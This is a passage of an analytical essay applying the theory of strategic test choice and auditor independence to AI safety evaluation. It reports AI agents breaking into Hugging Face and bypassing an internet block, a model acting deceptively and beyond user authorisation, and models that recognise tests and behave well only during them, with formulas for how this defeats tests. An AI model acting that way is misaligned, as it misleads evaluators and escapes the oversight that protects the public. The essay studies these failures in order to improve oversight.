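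A regulator that has some idea of the applicant pool should also be more lenient than the rule suggests. In Tetenov's model, quality varies continuously, so the only extra applicants a slightly laxer test attracts are those whose products are barely harmful. The test also approves more good products, and that benefit outweighs the harm. His rule becomes the best choice only as the share of bad applicants approaches 100%. This objection is weaker if unsafe AI models are very harmful rather than slightly below standard.

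Very low false-pass rates are hard to verify. A tester would have to try about 3,000 independent unsafe models without a false pass to claim a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Raising the application fee may be easier. If the false-pass rate is 5% and approval is worth $10 billion, a fee of about $500 million would deter unsafe developers, while a safe developer with a 55% chance of passing would still find it worth paying. But the fee has to grow with the value of approval, or it will exclude small developers with safe models.

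Taken further, this idea makes the test unnecessary. Tetenov considers applicants who know their product's quality and choose how much to spend on evidence. If good products are worth more to their owners than bad ones, the regulator can approve anyone who spends as much as approval would be worth to the owner of a product that does neither good nor harm. Owners of harmful products won't pay that much. The regulator learns from the spending alone, so the money could go on a trial that reveals nothing about the product. This doesn't work well for AI if an unsafe model can earn its developer as much as a safe one.

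Hidden retries weaken deterrence only if the developer pays less than full price for each one. When every attempt costs $10 million, a 5% chance of winning $200 million is worth no more than the attempt costs. If one payment covers three attempts, an unsafe model passes at least once 14% of the time, and its developer expects to win $28.5 million. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the theory to an applicant that keeps collecting data and stops whenever it likes. One scheme in the paper pays the applicant when the accumulated evidence first reaches certain levels. It uses a scale on which an ineffective product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. With a $10 million entry cost, the regulator could offer rewards worth $100 million at level 20 and $500 million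 at level 100. Each adds at most $5 million to an ineffective applicant's expected reward, so the applicant can't expect to profit no matter when it stops. The scheme requires all the data to be counted, including disappointing results.

A developer may also want approval for several uses at once. Whether the tests should then be stricter depends on how study costs rise with the number of uses, according to *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2026). If one $10 million study covers five uses worth $200 million each, the false-pass rate for each use should fall from 5% to 1%. If every use needs its own $10 million study, 5% is still low enough.

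Bates and colleagues show that applicants who dislike risk are easier to deter, but some with good products may stay away too. Their basic calculation also leaves out lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation, which further discourage applicants with bad products.

Deterrence can give the regulator information even before the test. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) uses an applicant's decision to pay for a trial as evidence of what it privately believes. Suppose approval on the same $10 million test is worth only $25 million. A developer then needs at least a 40% chance of passing to break even, so one that applies must believe its model is at least 70% likely to be safe. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) cautions that a regulator that doesn't know applicants' beliefs can draw such conclusions only if their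 choices are informative. When approval is worth billions, nearly everyone applies, so the regulator learns very little from the decision to apply.

Finally, the rule has to define an unsafe model in a way that developers can't get around. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds that some reasonable requirements, such as a minimum accuracy for the worst-served group of users, can be gamed through randomisation. Suppose the minimum is 80%. One model is right 95% of the time for one group and 70% for another, and a second model has the opposite pattern. Both break the rule, but a company that picks between them at random for each user reaches 82.5% for both groups. The paper suggests a substitute measure that mixing can't defeat, or a more conservative rule.

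### Taking the choice of auditor away from firms

All these rules depend on the tester reporting honestly. A developer that chooses and pays its tester can undermine a strict legal standard by finding one who will report a pass even if the model fails. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem in a field experiment in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

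Industrial plants there had to buy yearly pollution audits from private firms and submit them. Auditors needed a certificate, could lose it for false reports and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Although these rules looked strict, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, since plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

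The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system. Under this system, each plant got a randomly chosen auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plants. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

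Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the plants' auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of readings as just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% in the colleges' measurements. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

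The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from hiring more honest firms. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

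The legal limits stayed the same, so in the theory's terms the reform raised precision, not strictness. We can estimate precision roughly if we assume that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty. Under the old system, about 65% of readings above the limit passed, so precision was 0.35. Under the new one, about 14% passed, so precision rose to 0.86, a gain for the public that few changes to a pass mark could match.

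The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because the treated plants received all of it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support each other, because higher pay without checks leaves room for bribes, and checks do little if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to find work. They also have non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the new system's particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

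The reform also relied on a regulator that acted on bad results, since more honest audits might have changed little if nobody had used them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cited about a quarter of the plants for violations and cut off electricity or water to about 10%.

### How official AI rules compare

The American framework for testing frontier AI is voluntary, but developers that take part cannot choose the test. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework follows an executive order of 2 June 2026 and that the White House had completed it by early August. It covers only a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

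The government measures this ability with a classified set of tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that a model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the first release to selected partners, but it does not ban the model.

Keeping a test secret makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for it. But if the results also stay secret, they can't change what customers believe, so the developer gains no trust by taking part. The framework also has no equivalent of k/b, because a developer with something to hide can decline to take part.

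The Federation's main criticism is that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would keep the final decision. Like the Gujarat reform, the proposal separates the assessor's income from the company. But it adds a second opinion on the government's standard, whereas the colleges in Gujarat checked private auditors.

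The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor improves precision only if it is free to report bad news. If the company can choose, pay and replace its auditor, the accord repeats the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

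American states are also moving towards outside assessment. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. A mandate stops developers from avoiding tests altogether, as they can under a voluntary scheme. But it doesn't make the audits accurate, as Gujarat's old system showed. Audits were mandatory there, and a plant that submitted none risked closure.

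Mandates can also be too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour much. It also describes other proposals, including private organisations that certify models, a single testing body, government approval before release, and outside assessors based inside AI companies. The proposals differ in who chooses and pays the assessor.

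The EU AI Act is binding, but it leaves open much of how strict a test must be. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. *Governance-as-Code* points out that the Act gives no number for this level, and proposes the public minimum described above for that reason. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

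Separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, but the Act sets no pass mark for the results. Developers therefore can't legally skip the evaluation, but they still have some say in how demanding it is.

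## How far the models fit tests of frontier AI

In the theory, the developer knows whether its model is safe, chooses a test with known properties and gets an honest verdict. Tests of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, differ on all three points.

### What developers know about their models

Developers know much more about their models than outside testers do. Kumari writes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that developers test their models throughout training and that much of the testing still happens inside the companies. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

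Outside testers also get little time. NPR reports that OpenAI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days for SecureBio to evaluate Astra before release, but SecureBio got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

However, a developer with all these advantages can still miss a serious danger. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

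OpenAI noticed a smaller incident much faster. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI doesn't claim to know everything about its models. It says it uses outside testers partly to protect against "self-confirmation", and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its hope that they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". In November, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

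It is therefore more realistic to assume that the developer only has a better guess than its audience does. If the developer's reward depends only on trust, this assumption changes little, because a developer that is more confident than the audience ranks the tests in the same order as one that is certain. But the assumption matters if the developer would also bear losses from an accident.

Suppose a developer thinks its model is 80% likely to be safe. It gains 1 from deploying a safe model and loses 5 from deploying an unsafe one. A pass on any test is enough for approval, and precision is 0.5. On the most lenient test, a safe model always passes and an unsafe one passes half the time, so the developer's expected payoff is 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.3. On the strictest test, a safe model passes half the time and an unsafe one never passes, so the expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A developer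 certain that its model is safe would choose the most lenient test, because its expected payoff would be 1, compared with 0.5 on the strictest.

Doubt can thus push a developer towards the test the public wants, but only if the developer is aware of its doubt and bears enough of the cost of an accident. If the same developer wrongly thought its model was 95% likely to be safe, it would choose the most lenient test. A developer that wants to learn about its model can also run a strict test privately, then take a lenient one in public.

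### How much anyone knows about the tests

In the theory, audiences know how strict and precise a test is, but for AI safety tests even the evaluators don't know this. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results vary more as systems become more complex. Companies usually mention evaluation results in a "system card" when they release a model, but often give few details of how they got those results.

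The same test can also give different results for the same model. OpenAI points out that performance depends on the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and controls how it works through a task. A dangerous model might fail a test with one harness and pass it with another. The kind of question matters too. According to Kumari, an Anthropic paper of 13 November 2026 warns that single prompts may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

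Lack of time lowers precision further. In the earlier example, safe models scored 60 on average, unsafe ones scored 40 and the standard deviation was 10, so a cut-off of 50 had a precision of 0.68. Suppose that evaluation took 20 days and all the variation came from luck with the questions. A four-day evaluation would have time for only a fifth as many questions, so the standard deviation would rise to about 22 and precision would fall to 0.35. With a starting belief of 0.3, a pass would then raise the belief to 0.47 instead of 0.69.

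Limited access has a similar effect. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier research that found many rigorous audits need more than "black-box" access, which only lets testers send inputs and see outputs. Until recently, testers also often got only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates frontier models, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and monitoring as on the model.

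The audience can interpret a single pass without knowing the test's exact precision. Suppose a test has a strictness of 0.2 and the audience thinks its precision is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Unsafe models then pass either 60% of the time or never, which averages 30%, the same as if precision were known to be 0.5. Whether precision is uncertain in this way or known to be 0.5, a pass raises the audience's belief that the model is safe from 0.3 to 0.53.

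Uncertainty about the test's precision matters when a model passes twice. If precision were known to be 0.5 and errors were independent, a second pass would raise the belief to 0.75. When precision is uncertain, the belief rises only to 0.60, because both passes may come from the same bad test. Several passes on similar tests are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of passes on tests with independent errors.

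A developer that knows more about the tests than its audience does can also choose a test that looks more precise than it is. An audience that suspects this should give a pass less weight, even if it has estimated the average test's precision correctly.

The tests still have some value. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, told NPR that evaluation results remain among the best evidence the industry has on the safety of its models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said there is now fairly strong evidence that current AIs don't game their tasks to pursue goals far beyond the task.

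### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test can behave well during it and badly afterwards. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. In its example, an AI coding assistant is equally likely to be aligned, meaning it aims to write secure code, or misaligned. A company runs 1,000 tests and deploys the assistant only if it never writes insecure code during them.

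If misaligned assistants misbehaved at random in 1% of tasks, passing every test would lower the odds that an assistant is misaligned from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that can tell tests from real use will pass every time, so passing leaves the odds even.

Tests still limit the harm if the assistant can't tell them from real use. For example, suppose the company plans to use the assistant 10,000 times, and a misaligned assistant tries to produce as much insecure code as possible. Its best strategy is to misbehave in about one task in 1,000, which gives it a 37% chance of passing all the tests. On average, including the cases where it fails and is never deployed, it produces insecure code fewer than four times. An assistant that always recognises a test could produce insecure code all 10,000 times.

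*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models recognise tests, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means that, given one example from a test and one from real use, it would rate the test example as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92.

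Models have improved a great deal since then. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching. When a model recognises a test, the test becomes less precise only if the model then behaves differently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's joint research with OpenAI has shown that recognition does affect behaviour.

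*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) gives a formula for how recognising tests lowers a model's measured failure rate. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of real cases and recognises each test case as a test with probability d. If recognition reduces its misbehaviour by a share ε, its failure rate in the test is p(1 − dε).

The next table applies this formula to a test with 100 cases that allows at most one failure. Safe models misbehave in 1% of cases and unsafe ones in 5%. Unsafe models behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test case (ε = 1), and safe models don't change their behaviour. Strictness is 0.26 throughout, and the starting belief is 0.3.

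| Chance of recognising a test case (d) | Pass rate of unsafe models | Precision (κ) | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | −0.17 | 0.26 |

When unsafe models recognise 80% of the test cases, they fail exactly as often as safe ones, so no pass mark, however strict, can distinguish them. When they recognise 90%, a pass is evidence that the model is unsafe. Gill and Sgroi rule this case out by assuming that precision is above zero. After a pass, an audience that didn't know unsafe models could recognise test cases would still raise its belief that the model is safe to 0.89.

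*Conformance as a Distribution* proposes a "sealed" audit, in which the auditor secretly selects cases from the system's real use. The system can't detect which cases count, so it fails as often in the audit as in deployment. This fixes the problem in principle, but only for a model already in use. A test before release has to imitate real use so closely that the model can't distinguish the two.

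### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

AI developers choose their outside testers, as the theory assumes. But the theory also assumes that the tester is neutral, and an AI evaluator may depend on the developer. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two recent laws on AI evaluators, points out in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess. She described their attitude as "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

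An evaluator can have this problem without taking money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, said in one report that it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. It also said that this use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship", according to NPR. Farhi and colleagues' theory predicts this pressure, though the disclosure doesn't show that METR softened any findings.

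Other ties are commercial or personal. The consulting firm Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, also helps promote Anthropic's products to businesses. Some METR staff have close relationships with people who work at AI companies. NPR reports that the field has only a few dozen organisations, which makes it hard to find experts with no such ties.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the situation to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, much like the central fund in the Gujarat pollution experiment. Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

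Evaluators and developers also disagree over what evaluators may publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications.

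Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions. It said that when it has worked with an evaluator before, the evaluator controls the methods and conclusions and decides what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it didn't seek to approve full reports but did remove confidential information. Removing this information can hide evidence of risk, because trade secrets often include details readers need to judge a model's safety.

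In September, both companies also promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists four assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and examine its monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings.

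OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access", but critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the new programme falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

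The dispute also involves three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information. Whichever account is right, employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to tell an evaluator where to look.

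The terms of Apollo's work show how a developer can influence a test without setting its pass mark. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods, and to employees whom OpenAI has approved. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, but not because it is unfavourable. In the theory's terms, the choice of claims partly determines which test the model takes, and the limits on access make that test less precise.

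But the terms also make it harder to hide bad results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a rule that Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, however, Apollo can report the refusal, and readers can treat it as a possible bad sign, as in the argument about why silent sellers reveal themselves. Apollo can also explain how cuts and limits affect its conclusions, which helps readers judge how precise the assessment was.

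An evaluator is in a stronger position when it examines several developers at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR says that, except where noted, the companies made no further cuts that were important to its conclusions. Participation was voluntary, but a company that refuses to join its rivals in such an exercise can't easily pass as one that simply hasn't been tested.

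### Tests that lead to repairs

In the theory, an unsafe model stays unsafe, but in practice developers usually repair a model after a bad result and test it again. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described this cycle to NPR as part of how developers decide whether to release a model.

In the next worked example, the audience knows that thirty of a hundred models are safe, that precision is 0.5 and that a developer whose model fails gets one more attempt. It also knows that, of the unsafe models that fail, repairs make half safe and leave the rest unchanged.

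| Test | After a fail | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most lenient | No second attempt | 30 | 35 | 0.46 |
| Most lenient | Repair and second attempt | 47.5 | 43.75 | 0.52 |
| Strictest | No second attempt | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Strictest | Repair and second attempt | 40 | 0 | 1 |

Repairs help most on the strictest test, because every unsafe model fails it and goes back to be fixed. If an unsafe model does nine times as much harm as a safe one does good, the public gains 0.40B from this test with repairs, up from 0.15B without them. The test also becomes less daunting for the developer of a safe model, because the model now has a 75% chance of passing within two attempts instead of a 50% chance with one.

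This depends on the repairs removing the danger. If developers instead train failed models just to pass the most lenient test, all one hundred models eventually pass and the belief stays at 0.3. An evaluator can tell these cases apart only with a test that the developer hasn't used for training.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare example of a failure that the public heard about. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved the model's planned October release. In internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting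 its work to users. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar account in The New York Times.

The case shows that a developer can set a standard that its own commercial model fails, disclose the failure, and give up a planned release as a result. But OpenAI was already under close scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, so its decision may not show what a developer would do without that scrutiny.

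One disclosed failure also can't show how strict OpenAI's tests are. Outsiders don't know whether a fairly safe model failed a strict test or a very unsafe model failed a lenient one. They don't know how many other models failed without an announcement, either. The failure is weak evidence that OpenAI's passes are informative about safety, but it isn't enough to estimate a failure rate.

Jain's explanation also suggests that safety is harder to repair than in the worked example. According to Mint, OpenAI had reduced the model's tendency to give up on difficult tasks, or "laziness", but had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A repair that makes a model ask permission more often may make it less useful, so the developer has a commercial reason to stop as soon as the model passes the test.

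### Game theory about AI testing

It is hard to find a formal model from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI developer chooses its evaluator or how strict its test is. Researchers have modelled several related problems, but usually someone else makes the choice. In Kovařík and colleagues' paper, for instance, the AI behaves strategically and the company follows a fixed deployment rule.

*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) also treats the AI agents as the players, using the Hugging Face attack as its example. In the paper's model, one way to restrain the agents is to make them think they are more likely to be caught. A company could do this with honeytokens, which are fake data that trigger an alarm when an attacker tries to use them. This may prevent harm, but agents that behave well only because they expect to be caught could still be dangerous elsewhere.

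*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) is closer to the theory because the company has private information. It studies machine unlearning, or removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. The company privately chooses how thoroughly to do this, and an auditor chooses how much to inspect. The paper finds that outcomes differ depending on whether the auditor announces its inspection policy in advance or keeps it secret. Here the company chooses quality and the auditor chooses the test, whereas in Gill and Sgroi's model the firm's quality is fixed and the firm chooses the test.

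*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates developers, evaluators, funders and users together. In one case, the evaluator charges for each submission and lets developers select their best result. Developers with larger budgets would submit more often, and funders would mistake their inflated scores for quality. The paper offers only a small comparison of this case, so it is more useful for describing the danger than for estimating its size.

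*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a developer's decision about when, and to whom, to release an AI model that can find software flaws, rather than how strict a safety test to choose. Attackers only need a working attack, while defenders must fix the flaw, test the fix and wait for users to install it. Giving both sides the model at the same time therefore doesn't help the defenders and can leave them worse off. In the paper's calculations, releasing it to defenders first is best for them and for the developer. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the calculations use capability estimates from a panel of language models rather than direct measurements.

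The result still matters for the choice of test because it adds an option between approving a model and refusing it. An early release to defenders could work like the safeguards discussed earlier, so a regulator could accept a more lenient test for that limited release and ask for a stricter one before everyone gets access.
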